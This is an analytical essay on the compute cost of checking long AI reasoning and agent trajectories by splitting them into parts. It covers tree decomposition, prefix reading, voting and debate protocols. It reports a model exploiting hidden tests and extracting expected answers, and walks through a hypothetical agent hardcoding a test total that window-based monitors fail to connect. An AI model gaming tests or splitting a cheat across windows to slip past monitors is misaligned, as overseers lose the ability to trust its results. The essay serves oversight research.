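# What it costs to check very long AI reasoning and agent runs by breaking them into parts

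## What is checked, and how an overseer checks it in parts

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to check AI models' work when they produce more of it, and sometimes harder work, than people have time to judge. One proposal is to let a powerful model do its task without splitting it up, in whatever way works best, and then have a separate system check the record. That system breaks one large question ("was this done properly?") into many small ones, each of which a person or a cheaper model can answer without seeing the whole record. Small questions are easier to answer reliably than large ones. The drawback may be cost, because an agent that has worked for many hours can leave a record as long as several novels, which takes far more questions to check than the handful needed for a page of reasoning.

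### Trajectories and episodes

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of one. *FC-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, uses a measured ratio of about 4.1 characters per token, so a printed page of 3,000 characters holds a little over 700 tokens. Recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, in which they try an approach, test it, find a mistake and start again.

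An agent is a language model with tools. *FlowPlan* (2026) describes coding agents, in which the model can search, read and edit files and run commands. After each tool call, the result is added to the conversation and the model picks its next action, until it decides the task is complete. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) distinguishes the agent's reasoning messages, which don't change the software environment, from its other actions. This distinction matters for checking because the reasoning may explain a harmful action but cannot itself delete a file.

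An episode, which many papers call a rollout, is one attempt at a task. The trajectory is the full record of that attempt. *SERA* (2026) defines it for coding agents as the sequence of actions, observations and reasoning. For a model without tools, it is the reasoning text and the answer. The policy is the model that produces the trajectory, and the overseer is the human or AI that judges it.

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

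In reinforcement learning, the policy makes attempts, something scores them, and training adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One common version compares several attempts at the same task and weights each attempt by its score minus the average score. Suppose the policy tries to fix a bug eight times and succeeds three times, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.375, so each successful attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and each failed one gets 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The update makes the tokens that the policy wrote in the successful attempts more probable, and those in the failed ones less probable, in proportion to the weights.

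A single score thus covers the whole episode, which may run to tens of thousands of tokens. If the policy reached that score by cheating, the update reinforces the cheating along with everything else. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. A grader that checks only whether the tests pass would reward this behavior.

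Automatic graders have nevertheless helped the field make a lot of progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. An overseer that reads trajectories could score this harder-to-check work, and could lower the score for bad conduct in coding and mathematics tasks.

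### From factored cognition to a decomposing overseer

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a research project under way at the non-profit by 2018, is the best-known statement of the idea of dividing a hard question among many small workers. It starts with a person who has a computer and 15 minutes. She can look up facts, do calculations and weigh considerations, but she probably can't give a good answer about a field of physics she has never heard of. In the next step, she can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Each copy can then have 100 copies of its own, and so on.

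She still spends only 15 minutes. The labour underneath her is another matter: one layer of copies brings the total to about 25 hours, two layers to about 2,500 hours and three to about 250,000. (This is simple arithmetic on the thought experiment, and assumes that everyone uses the full allowance.)

Ought coined the term "factored cognition" for mechanisms that break sophisticated thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. These tasks form a decomposition tree, with the original question at the top and each question branching into smaller ones. At every level, the answers to the smaller questions are combined to answer the question above them. A subcall is one run of a model on one small part of the job, or one question put to a person.

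Ought wanted to use the tree to produce reasoning. It planned to record how people deliberate in narrow contexts, train a model to imitate them, and apply the model repeatedly. An enormous tree is acceptable in theory under this plan, because the trained model can eventually replace whole branches of it. But it is doubtful whether all thinking can be divided this way. Someone solving a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook relies on concepts she built up over weeks, and it is far from clear how a crowd of people working 15 minutes each would replace those concepts.

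An end-to-end policy avoids that doubt, at least for the work itself, because it sees the whole task, is trained on the result, and doesn't have to break its thinking into small pieces. Only the overseer breaks the work into parts. The rest of this discussion concerns the resources this arrangement requires. They are harder to keep down than under Ought's original plan, because the overseer has to run real subcalls on every episode it checks unless someone trains a model to predict its verdicts with less compute. The textbook problem also remains to some extent, since some judgements about a piece of work may depend on understanding all of it. Ought's researchers also tested checking in parts, which they called factored evaluation. Their 2020 report covers experiments in which people evaluated structured arguments about film reviews one step at a time.

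### A bug fix, checked in parts

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix an invoicing program that gives the wrong total whenever a customer has a discount. The agent takes 40 steps and produces a trajectory of 36,000 tokens, both ordinary for a run in 2026.

The overseer wants to know whether the agent fixed the bug by acceptable means and did nothing else that the user would object to. It could put the bug report and the entire trajectory into one model call and ask for a verdict, which is a single reading. An overseer that works in parts begins by splitting the question:

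- Does the final change to the code correct the cause of the wrong total?
- Did the tests pass because the code is now right, or for some other reason?
- Did any command reach outside the task, for instance by deleting unrelated files or opening a network connection?

One subcall can answer the question about the final change using only the bug report and the patch, which lists the lines the agent added and removed. The questions about the tests and the commands concern everything the agent did, so the overseer cuts the trajectory into nine windows of 4,000 tokens and uses a separate subcall for each question on each window, which makes 18 subcalls. Two more subcalls each combine the nine answers to one question, and a last one turns the three results into a verdict, for a total of 22. The 18 window subcalls read 72,000 tokens, twice the length of the trajectory. Asking both questions in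 one subcall per window would cut the total to 13 and halve the reading, but a subcall looking for two things might miss one.

Some misconduct is hard to catch because no single window reveals it. Suppose that at step 11, in the third window, the agent opens the test file and sees that the expected total is 118.00. That is fine, since careful programmers read the tests. At step 33, in the eighth window, the agent adds a table of "legacy prices" to the program, with a single entry of 118.00 for the invoice that the test uses. Someone who sees only the eighth window cannot tell whether the entry is a genuine business rule or a copied answer. In a similar case, METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer to a task.

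The overseer will catch the trick only if the subcall on the third window reports the number, the subcall on the eighth reports the table entry, and the subcall above them puts the two together. Each window's subcall therefore has to report facts to the subcall above, not just answer "yes" or "no". This makes the answers longer, and whoever writes the questions has to guess in advance which facts will matter. Alternatively, the overseer can use prefix reading, which shows each subcall everything that came before its window. The eighth subcall would then see the test file directly, but the early text would be reread for every later window, so the total amount of text read would grow faster than the trajectory.

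### How long the records are

The most systematic counts of the length of written reasoning come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, whose data run up to April 2025. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 216 tokens per answer, about a third of a page. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, averaged 7,607 tokens, about ten pages. Answers were longer on competition mathematics, where Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1,436 tokens per problem in its ordinary mode and 26,990 with extended reasoning.

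Extending that line upwards indefinitely would be a mistake, because newer models need less text to get the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of later work by Epoch AI, reports that o4-mini used 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low effort setting matched that score with 5 million. Trajectories get longer mainly when people give the models harder tasks or let them think for longer.

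Agent runs need more care because papers count two different things: the length of the record and the total number of tokens that the agent's model, or policy, processes. The policy receives the whole conversation so far at every call. If each of the 40 steps in the invoicing example adds 900 tokens, the record comes to 36,000 tokens, but the policy has processed about 738,000 by the end. *FlowPlan* points out that caching, which reuses stored computation for text the model has already processed, reduces the computation needed for this repetition but not the number of tokens processed. The length of the record determines how much an overseer has to read if it reads each window once, while the larger number bears on what the policy cost to run.

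Records of routine coding work are fairly short. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a median of 36,000 tokens per trajectory for agents limited to 100 steps. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested two models from the same family on SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from real software issues. Across several ways of managing the conversation, it found medians of 39 to 42 turns for the smaller model and 70 to 74 for the larger one.

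Harder tasks leave far more to read. In *LoLBench* (2026), which sets agents to work on large software systems, the average attempt involved 145,800 generated tokens and 1.60 million uncached input tokens. Since the uncached count mostly leaves out repeats, the full record could approach 1.7 million tokens. About half of the uncached input came from finding the right place in the code, so much of what an overseer would read is source code that the agent only looked at. An overseer that read only the agent's own text would have about a twelfth as much to read, but it could not check what the agent had seen and would miss the test file in the invoicing example.

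The largest token totals are mostly repetition. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software projects, the median run used 7.6 million tokens and the largest used 877.4 million, but the models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens across all runs. With the model held fixed, changing the scaffold (the software around the model) shifted the median by a factor of up to twelve. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%, so an overseer could easily do most of its checking on failed runs.

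### What the time horizons add

Public discussion of long agent runs usually measures their length in hours. The standard measure is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it by estimating how long a human expert needs for each task, fitting a curve to the model's chance of success against that duration, and finding where the curve crosses 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore refers to human working time. Agents usually finish much sooner, and the horizon can't be converted directly into tokens.

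With that caveat, the growth has been steep. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, though METR's confidence interval for the latter ran from 5 to 66 hours. The test suite has too few long tasks to measure later models well. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks were that long. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gives anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how one scores the model's cheating.

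METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a suite with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the resulting time horizon as roughly a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, doubling every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, and the measurement is noisy. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The kind of task matters even more, as METR (2026) notes that horizons were 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software.

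Results from ordinary work are also less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that by October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of internal research tasks of two to four hours on their own, and 35% of those of four to eight hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as evidence that extrapolations from METR's chart badly overstate what agents can do in practice. He may well be right, but this reduces an overseer's work less than one might expect, because failed attempts also leave trajectories that somebody has to score during training.

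If a record of 1.7 million tokens were split the same way as the invoicing run, the windows alone would need about 850 subcalls. How quickly does the number of subcalls have to grow as trajectories get longer, and can a better procedure use fewer? What share of a model's training compute would the checking take? If checking every episode takes too much compute, is it enough to check a sample?

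## Counting the subcalls: when cost grows in step with length and when it grows faster

How fast the number of subcalls grows depends on what the overseer splits. If it cuts a trajectory into windows and reads each window once, the number grows in proportion to the trajectory's length. If it has to read each window together with everything before it, or compare every window with every other, the total amount of text it reads grows with the square of the length. If it has to trace an argument back to more and more basic claims, the number of subcalls grows exponentially with the argument's depth and hardly depends on the length of the text.

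### Reading each window once

Take a trajectory of L tokens and windows of w tokens. The bottom of the decomposition tree needs L/w subcalls. If each subcall on the level above combines b answers (b is the branching factor), that level needs L/(w·b) subcalls, the next one L/(w·b²), and so on up to a single subcall at the top. The total is

(L/w) × (1 + 1/b + 1/b² + …) ≈ (L/w) × b/(b − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds b/(b − 1), however many levels the tree has. Apart from rounding, the combining subcalls therefore add at most a quarter to the number of subcalls at the bottom level when b is 5, and at most double it when b is 2.

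As a hypothetical example, suppose that w is 1,000, b is 5, and every subcall handles 2,000 tokens: 1,000 of material, 800 of instructions and context, and 200 of verdict. A combining subcall also gets 1,000 tokens of material, because it reads five verdicts of 200 tokens each. A trajectory of 50,000 tokens then needs 50 subcalls at the bottom, 10 above them, then 2, then 1, for a total of 63. Together they handle 126,000 tokens, about 2.5 times the length of the trajectory.

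A trajectory of 5 million tokens needs 5,000 + 1,000 + 200 + 40 + 8 + 2 + 1 = 6,251 subcalls. They process 12.5 million tokens, which is again 2.5 times the trajectory's length. So checking a trajectory a hundred times longer takes about a hundred times as much compute, and the policy presumably used much more compute to produce it too.

The wait for a verdict grows much more slowly, because subcalls on the same level can run at the same time. The short trajectory takes four rounds and the long one seven. *Efficiency of Problem Decomposition*, a blog post, makes the same point about two-way splits: 2^k parts need 2^k − 1 combining steps, but each part is only k levels below the top. It also counts 2^k − 1 splitting steps, which the example leaves out because a few lines of code can cut a text every 1,000 tokens. If a model had to choose each cut, the 63 subcalls would become 76 and the multiple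 would rise from 2.5 to 3.0.

Roy, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result in *The Y-Combinator for LLMs*, for a system they built to answer questions about long documents. The system splits the text into k parts, splits those again, and runs the model only on the smallest pieces. With d levels of splitting, it makes exactly k^d + 1 model calls, including one to identify the type of task. When ordinary code combines the answers, the total cost is at most a fixed multiple of the text's length.

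The number of levels, d, must be a whole number, so splitting can produce more pieces than necessary. For 50,000 tokens and pieces of at most 1,000, five-way splitting needs three levels and produces 125 pieces of 400 tokens, although 50 full-size pieces would be enough. Two-way splitting needs six levels and produces 64 pieces. Roy and colleagues conclude that splitting in two is most efficient, but they minimise an upper bound that includes the loss from rounding. An overseer that first cuts the text into full-size pieces and then groups them avoids this loss, and needs fewer subcalls as the branching factor increases.

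### What changes the multiple but not the growth

Asking two separate questions about every window doubles the number of subcalls. If neighbouring windows overlap by 200 tokens, a mistake on the boundary appears whole in at least one of them, but the number of windows rises by a quarter. Neither change affects how the number of subcalls grows with length.

Longer windows make checking cheaper because the instructions are repeated less often. With windows of 4,000 tokens and the other assumptions unchanged, the 50,000-token trajectory needs only 17 subcalls, and the multiple drops from 2.5 to about 1.4. But longer windows also make checking less accurate. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave GPT-5 the same kinds of task at lengths from about 8,000 to a million tokens and found that its answers got worse as the text got longer, and sooner on the more complex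 tasks. The overseer works in parts to avoid this loss of accuracy, so it can't lengthen its windows very far.

The length of the subcalls' reasoning has a larger effect. The example allows 200 tokens for a verdict, which is enough for a conclusion and a few facts but not for working anything out. If every subcall also reasoned for 5,000 tokens, it would handle 7,000 tokens instead of 2,000, and the multiple would rise from 2.5 to 8.8. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents a tool for diagnosing errors in written reasoning that uses one GPT-5 call per step to find the earlier steps on which it depends, with a limit of 10,000 tokens per call. If every subcall in the example reached that limit, the multiple would be about 15, though most calls probably stop well short of the limit. The model writes most of these tokens, and providers usually charge more for tokens it writes than for tokens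 it reads, so the bill would rise by more than the token count.

An overseer that chooses its own splits is harder to budget for than a fixed tree, whose cost can be calculated before it runs. Zhang and colleagues let a model write code that searches a long text, cuts it up and calls other models on the pieces. On a task that requires labelling almost every line of a 131,000-token text, a single GPT-5 call cost $0.14 on average and scored 44. Their method cost $0.43 with one layer of subcalls and scored 56. Adding a second layer raised the average cost to $1.10, with a standard deviation of $3.25, for practically the same score. Across their tests, the median run was cheaper than a single call, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer pulled the average up. They name "exploding sub-call costs" as a problem for future work.

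### Errors that fall between windows

The 2.5 in the example applies to a reading in which each subcall at the bottom sees at most one window. In the invoicing run, the agent read the total of 118.00 in the third window and copied it in the eighth. With five windows to a group, no subcall receives both facts until two levels above the bottom. That subcall can connect them only if each fact was included in its window's verdict and then kept in a further summary.

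A cheat that consists of two harmless-looking halves gets harder to catch as the trajectory gets longer. In the 5-million-token tree, facts from opposite ends of the trajectory are read together only at the top. The larger of the two verdicts there covers 3,125 windows, or 3.1 million tokens, in 200 tokens. A number that looked harmless in one window is unlikely to survive that much compression. A tree can keep the same cost per token at any length only because each level discards four fifths of what it reads, and the discarded part can easily include the cheat.

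The obvious remedy is prefix reading. The first subcall reads one window, the second reads two, and the last of n reads all n, which makes n(n + 1)/2 windows in total. For 50 windows that is 1,275, or about 25 times the length of the trajectory. For 5,000 windows it is 12.5 million, or 2,500 times. The number of subcalls still grows in step with length, so someone who counts only subcalls would miss the problem. *When the Chain Breaks* uses prefix reading, since each call that looks for a step's premises includes the preceding reasoning, which is practical for a few dozen steps of mathematics.

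The overseer can instead compare every pair of windows and ask whether the two contradict each other or together reveal a trick. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 1,225 for 50 windows and about 12.5 million for 5,000. Each comparison includes two windows and so handles 3,000 tokens. The table gives the tokens handled as a multiple of the trajectory's length, under the example's assumptions. The row for prefix reading counts only the trajectory text.

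| | 50,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each window once, in a tree | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Prefix reading | 25 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Every pair of windows | 74 | 750 | 7,500 |

Comparing every pair of windows would still miss a trick that is visible only when three windows are read together. Checking every triple takes 19,600 subcalls for 50 windows and about 21 billion for 5,000.

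### Ways to connect distant parts more cheaply

One way to avoid the quadratic cost is to have subcalls extract facts and ordinary code compare them. Zhang and colleagues sort long-text tasks by how the work grows with length. Finding one phrase takes roughly the same work at any length, labelling every line takes work in proportion to length, and listing all pairs of entries that meet some condition takes work in proportion to the square of the length. They built a test of this last kind, where leaving comparisons to code matters. On texts of only 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 in a single call. The recursive system with one layer of subcalls scored 58 and cost $0.33 per question, compared with $0.16 for the single call.

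Roy and colleagues explain how a quadratic task can cost so little. The model labels each entry once, so the number of calls grows in proportion to the length, and a program then goes through all the pairs. A computer can compare 12.5 million pairs of short labels very quickly. An overseer could check the invoicing run the same way. Subcalls would list every number that the agent read in a test and every number that it wrote into the program, and a script would look for matches. It would find 118.00 at once. But somebody has to anticipate that kind of cheating and decide what to extract, and the script would miss a policy that stored half the expected total and doubled it later.

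Another approach is to find the few earlier steps that each step relies on. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) proposed checking each step against only its necessary premises, on the theory that irrelevant material made models miss mistakes when they examined the whole solution at once. If no step has more than a handful of premises, the cost of checking grows only in proportion to length. However, the policy has to list the premises for each step, and an overseer that distrusts the policy can hardly rely on that list.

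Finding the premises independently makes the cost quadratic again. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing it. In the first, a single call per step sees all the earlier steps and picks out the premises, which is prefix reading. In the second, a separate call judges every pair of steps. The pairwise version was more expensive and mostly worse. On incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, 68% of the premises GPT-4o chose were correct with the pairwise method, compared with 85% with a single call per step, because the pairwise method tended to include steps that mattered only indirectly.

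The same experiments suggest that prefix reading doesn't reliably catch errors between windows, even where it is practical. Mukherjee and colleagues looked at steps that are valid in themselves but rest on an earlier mistake. GPT-4o identified 13% of them when it saw the whole solution up to that point, and 45% when it judged each step separately and a program followed the links between steps. For Llama 3.1 70B the figures were 12% and 58%. The experiments used 2024 models and short school problems, and another model supplied the reference labels, so the percentages won't carry over to a modern agent run. Still, these models usually missed the connection even with all the text in view.

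### What caching changes

Model providers charge less for cached tokens, passing on part of what caching saves them. Prefix reading suits caching because each subcall's text begins with exactly what the previous subcall read. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the usual price, the overseer pays full price for the first reading of each window and a tenth of that for every repeat. At 50 windows, the multiple falls from 25 to about 3.5, which is not much more than the tree costs. At 5,000 windows, it falls from 2,500 to about 250.

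So caching makes prefix reading practical for trajectories of moderate length, but for long enough ones the cost still grows with the square of the length. Another tenfold increase in length would bring the multiple to about 2,500, even with the discount.

The underlying computation doesn't become linear either. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) points out that even with a cache, a model must attend to all the preceding tokens to produce each new one, so the work per token rises with the length of the context. If a system splits its work into separate contexts, the work per token depends on the length of the longest one instead. Attending to earlier tokens is only part of the computation, though. Much of the work per token is the same at any length, and for short texts the difference is small.

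Caching also lowers the cost of the tree. If the 800 tokens of instructions and context are identical in every subcall and come first, they cost as much as 80 ordinary tokens, and the multiple drops from 2.5 to 1.6. The cost still grows linearly with length.

### Long texts and deep arguments

Every tree discussed so far splits a fixed amount of text into smaller pieces until each piece fits into a window, so a trajectory a hundred times longer adds only three levels. Other questions keep producing subquestions even when the text is short. Suppose a policy writes a one-page proof, and the overseer needs a justification for the proof's main claim. That justification rests on five further claims, each of which rests on five more, and so on. The tenth level has 5^10, or about 9.8 million, claims, although the proof fits into a single window.

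The same problem arises in software. Whether a change is safe depends on the functions it calls, whose behaviour depends on other functions, so the safety of a three-line patch can depend on a very large amount of code.

EleutherAI, an open research group, compared the two kinds of growth in an early experiment with GPT-3. In one task, the model simplified a nested arithmetic expression from the inside out, so each extra level of nesting added roughly one step. In the other, each function combined two values of the previous function, so each level doubled the number of values to compute. With the work broken into steps, accuracy at one, two and three levels was 66%, 39% and 17% on the nested expressions, and 22%, 5.7% and 0.9% on the functions. GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic and current models would do far better, but no model can avoid the doubling if it has to compute every value separately.

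The number of checks often doesn't have to grow exponentially with the depth of the argument. Two branches may rest on the same claim, and an overseer that stores its answers needs to check that claim only once. If the policy has written down every claim it uses, the length of the trajectory limits how many different claims there can be. An argument ten levels deep with 500 written claims then needs about 500 checks, not 9.8 million. Exponential growth is a risk mainly when the justifications are missing from the record and the overseer has to reconstruct them, or when it rechecks a claim each time another claim relies on it. This gives people who train models a practical reason to have them write out their justifications.

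### The tree with 10^30 nodes

Researchers sometimes discuss factored cognition with far larger trees. One argument in its favour imagines a tree of about 10^30 people or agents, the number reached if each asks two others for help, down to 99 levels below the top (2^100 − 1 is about 1.3 × 10^30). A group that large needn't reason like any single person. It could try a vast number of approaches by brute force, which weakens the objection based on the mathematics textbook.

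Obviously nobody proposes to run this tree. The plan was to approximate it by a procedure called iterated distillation and amplification, in which "amplification" means giving a worker helpers and "distillation" means training a model to imitate the result. It goes as follows:

1. A person answers questions with the help of two other people. A model learns from many such questions to give the trio's answer directly.
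2. The person now gets two copies of that model as helpers. Each copy stands in for three people, so the group imitates a tree of seven. A second model learns to give this group's answers.
3. With two copies of the second model as helpers, the group imitates a tree of 15, and a third model learns from that.

Each round roughly doubles the size of the tree that the newest model imitates, but only three workers have to run for any one question. After 99 rounds, the model imitates the whole tree. If each round used, for illustration, a million training questions, the whole procedure would take about 300 million runs, compared with 10^30 to run the full tree for a single question. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of levels, while the size of the tree grows exponentially.

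Ought's researchers noted in 2018 that automating 90% of the individual steps, rather than whole branches, would not make a tree of exponential size manageable, because a tenth of 10^30 steps is still 10^29.

The weak point is the imitation. If each round lost just 1% of the answers, about 37% would remain intact after 99 rounds. The argument for the 10^30 tree includes a factor of perhaps a hundred in the work of the whole process to allow for imperfect imitation, but that factor is a guess, and Ought's researchers expected that efficient imitation would be impossible for some subjects.

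An overseer that cuts trajectories into windows can run every node in its tree, whether there are 63 or 6,251. The astronomical numbers matter only if judging the work requires reconstructing a deep argument that the policy never wrote down. In that case the overseer would need either a trained substitute for most of the tree or a way to examine a few branches and ignore the rest.

### How errors add up

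The counts so far assume that every subcall gets its part right. Suppose instead that each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 63 subcalls are right is 0.99^63, or 53%. The chance that all 6,251 are right is less than one in 10^27, and on average about 63 of them will be wrong.

One per cent is an optimistic assumption by 2024 standards. Mukherjee and colleagues had GPT-4o judge steps in incorrect solutions using premises it had identified itself. It mislabelled about 6% of the correct steps and missed 45% of the ordinary mistakes. Current models are surely better at school mathematics, but an overseer will ask them about harder things.

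Not every wrong answer spoils the verdict, though, and false alarms grow with the length of the trajectory, while misses grow only with the number of levels in the tree. If an overseer rejects a trajectory when it finds misconduct in any window, every window of a harmless trajectory can cause a false alarm. At a rate of 1% per window, 50 windows produce at least one false alarm 39% of the time, and 5,000 windows produce about 50 of them. If the trajectory does contain one bad window, the overseer catches it as long as that window's subcall and the ones directly above it are correct. There are four such subcalls in the short tree and seven in the long one, so at the same error rate the chance of a catch falls only from 96% to 93%.

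Roy and colleagues blur this distinction in their accuracy theorem. They prove a lower bound on accuracy for the case in which every piece has to be right, and that bound shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. They then claim that accuracy falls much more slowly, as a power of the length, which doesn't follow from the bound. The slower decline applies when only a single path from the bottom to the top has to be right. For an overseer, the slower decline therefore applies to catching one bad window, while the exponential bound applies to clearing a long, innocent trajectory.

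The usual remedy is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. With three independent votes, a 1% error rate falls to about 0.03%. The table shows the chance that every answer in the tree is right.

| Votes per subcall | 63 subcalls | 6,251 subcalls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 98% | 16% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 94% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

Each extra pair of votes cuts the error rate by a factor of about 30, so a tree with 30 times as many subcalls needs only about two more votes on each to stay equally reliable. The number of votes therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of subcalls, and the total cost grows with N·log N for N subcalls. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) derived the same rule for a task of a million steps in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. In the example, taking five votes on everything raises the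 multiple from 2.5 to 12.5. This is expensive, but for long trajectories it costs far less than prefix reading.

The logarithm isn't always necessary. *On the Optimal Bounds for Noisy Computing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) summarises and sharpens results on getting reliable answers from unreliable parts, a problem that goes back at least to John von Neumann's 1956 work on circuits with faulty components. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether any of K windows is bad, and accepts a chance δ of a wrong answer. If it fixes the number of repeats in advance, it needs on the order of K·log(K/δ) questions. If it can choose each question based on earlier answers, on the order of K·log(1/δ) is enough, so the number of questions per window doesn't depend on K.

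Rechecking only the flagged windows saves most of the subcalls. In a harmless trajectory of 5,000 windows, the first pass wrongly flags about 50. A second check of those 50 leaves 0.5 windows flagged on average, and a third check almost always clears any that remain. This takes about 5,050 subcalls at the bottom of the tree, compared with 25,000 for five votes on every window. A bad window is caught only if all three checks flag it, so it escapes about 3% of the time. Reducing that risk requires rereading windows that looked clean, but how many times each one is reread depends on the risk the overseer will accept, not on the length of the trajectory.

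Checking how many windows are bad takes somewhat more work. *Noisy Computing of the Threshold Function* (2024) studies how to decide whether at least k of n items have some property, which takes on the order of n·log(k/δ) questions. An overseer that objects only at the tenth minor lapse would thus need more repeats per window than one that objects at the first, but again that number wouldn't grow with the length of the trajectory.

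All these results assume that errors in repeated answers are independent. That may be roughly true of random slips, but it is much less plausible for misleading text, which training rewards a policy for writing if it raises the score. If the agent in the invoicing run adds a sensible-sounding comment above its table of "legacy prices", five copies of the same model will probably all accept it, and the overseer will make the same mistake as with one copy while using five times as much compute.

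## Theorems on how few judgements can suffice

In every count so far, the overseer questions each part of the trajectory at least once. This would be impractical for long runs if people had to answer the questions. At five minutes per window, one person would need about ten working weeks to get through the 5,000 windows of a 5-million-token trajectory. Complexity theorists have proved that, under certain conditions, the number of human judgements needed to settle whether a piece of work is right doesn't have to grow with its length. The numbers below come from their proofs or from simple arithmetic on them, not from measurements on agent runs.

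### Computations that consult a judge

The theorems treat a piece of work as a computation of T steps. Most steps are mechanical, but some depend on a yes-or-no question that only human judgement can answer. Theorists call the source of these answers an oracle. It answers each question in a single step, and how it reached the answer can't be inspected. Checking the whole computation with real people could take up to T questions. The verifier, the part of the overseer that consults real people, is meant to establish whether the result is right with far fewer.

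*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. Her plan is to find the studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run the statistics. This plan is the computation, and the oracle judges whether a study has a "clear" flaw. A large literature requires a great many such judgements.

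The PCP theorem, the best-known result about checking in complexity theory, shows that one can write the solution to any problem in a large class in a form that a verifier can check, with some reliability, by reading three randomly chosen bits. Such results depend on an exact mathematical description of every step, which nobody has for human judgement. Theorists showed in the 1990s that the main theorems become false when the computation can consult a black box, called an oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a second model that competes with the first.

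### A rival names the faulty step

The idea of having two models argue in front of a weaker judge goes back to a 2018 proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, called debate. Their theory allowed the models unlimited computing power. The 2023 version is "doubly efficient" because the honest model needs little more work than the task itself and the verifier needs much less. Its simplest protocol has three steps:

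1. The policy writes out the whole computation, including its prediction of what a person would say to each question.
2. A rival model names one step that it claims is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and checks the step, asking the oracle at most one question. If the step is right, the policy wins; otherwise the rival does.

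The proof is that if the final result is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest rival can find it by redoing the computation. If every step is right, the verifier will accept whichever one the rival names. According to Theorem 5.3 in the paper, each of the two models needs on the order of T·log T work, and the verifier needs on the order of l·log T, where l is the length of a question to the oracle. The number of oracle questions is constant. The logarithms appear because pointing to a position in a longer record takes more digits.

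This protocol relies on cross-examination: the parties can question separate copies of each model that cannot communicate, and the verifier can look up parts of the record without reading the rest. Without cross-examination, a slower method still works. The policy describes the state of the computation at the halfway point, the rival picks the half it claims contains the error, and they repeat this on the chosen half, so a million steps take about 20 rounds. But in each round the verifier must check a full snapshot of the computation's memory, which is a lot of reading if the memory is an agent's entire working directory.

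In the invoicing run, a good rival would point to the table of "legacy prices" and to the test file that contains the same total. A person could then judge the matter in a minute. If the rival found both facts, it would present them together, whereas a decomposition tree might lose them in its summaries.

### When judges disagree

Theorem 5.3 assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. People don't, so the paper's main result, Theorem 6.2, allows random answers. At each step the policy states the probability that a person would say yes, for instance 3/4 that a rater would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study. The two models then draw the answer together. Each picks a number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop the whole part. The answer is yes if the result is no larger than the stated probability. Neither model can rig the draw as long as the other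 picks at random. The rival can stop at any step to dispute the stated probability, and the verifier then polls people on that one question.

A dishonest policy can now cheat by shifting every probability by an amount too small for anyone to notice, and over T steps these shifts can add up to a different conclusion. The theorem therefore requires the computation to be K-Lipschitz, which means that if the probabilities of all the oracle's answers shift by at most some amount, the probability of a favourable conclusion shifts by less than K times that amount. The number of questions to real people then grows with K², and doesn't depend on T if K doesn't.

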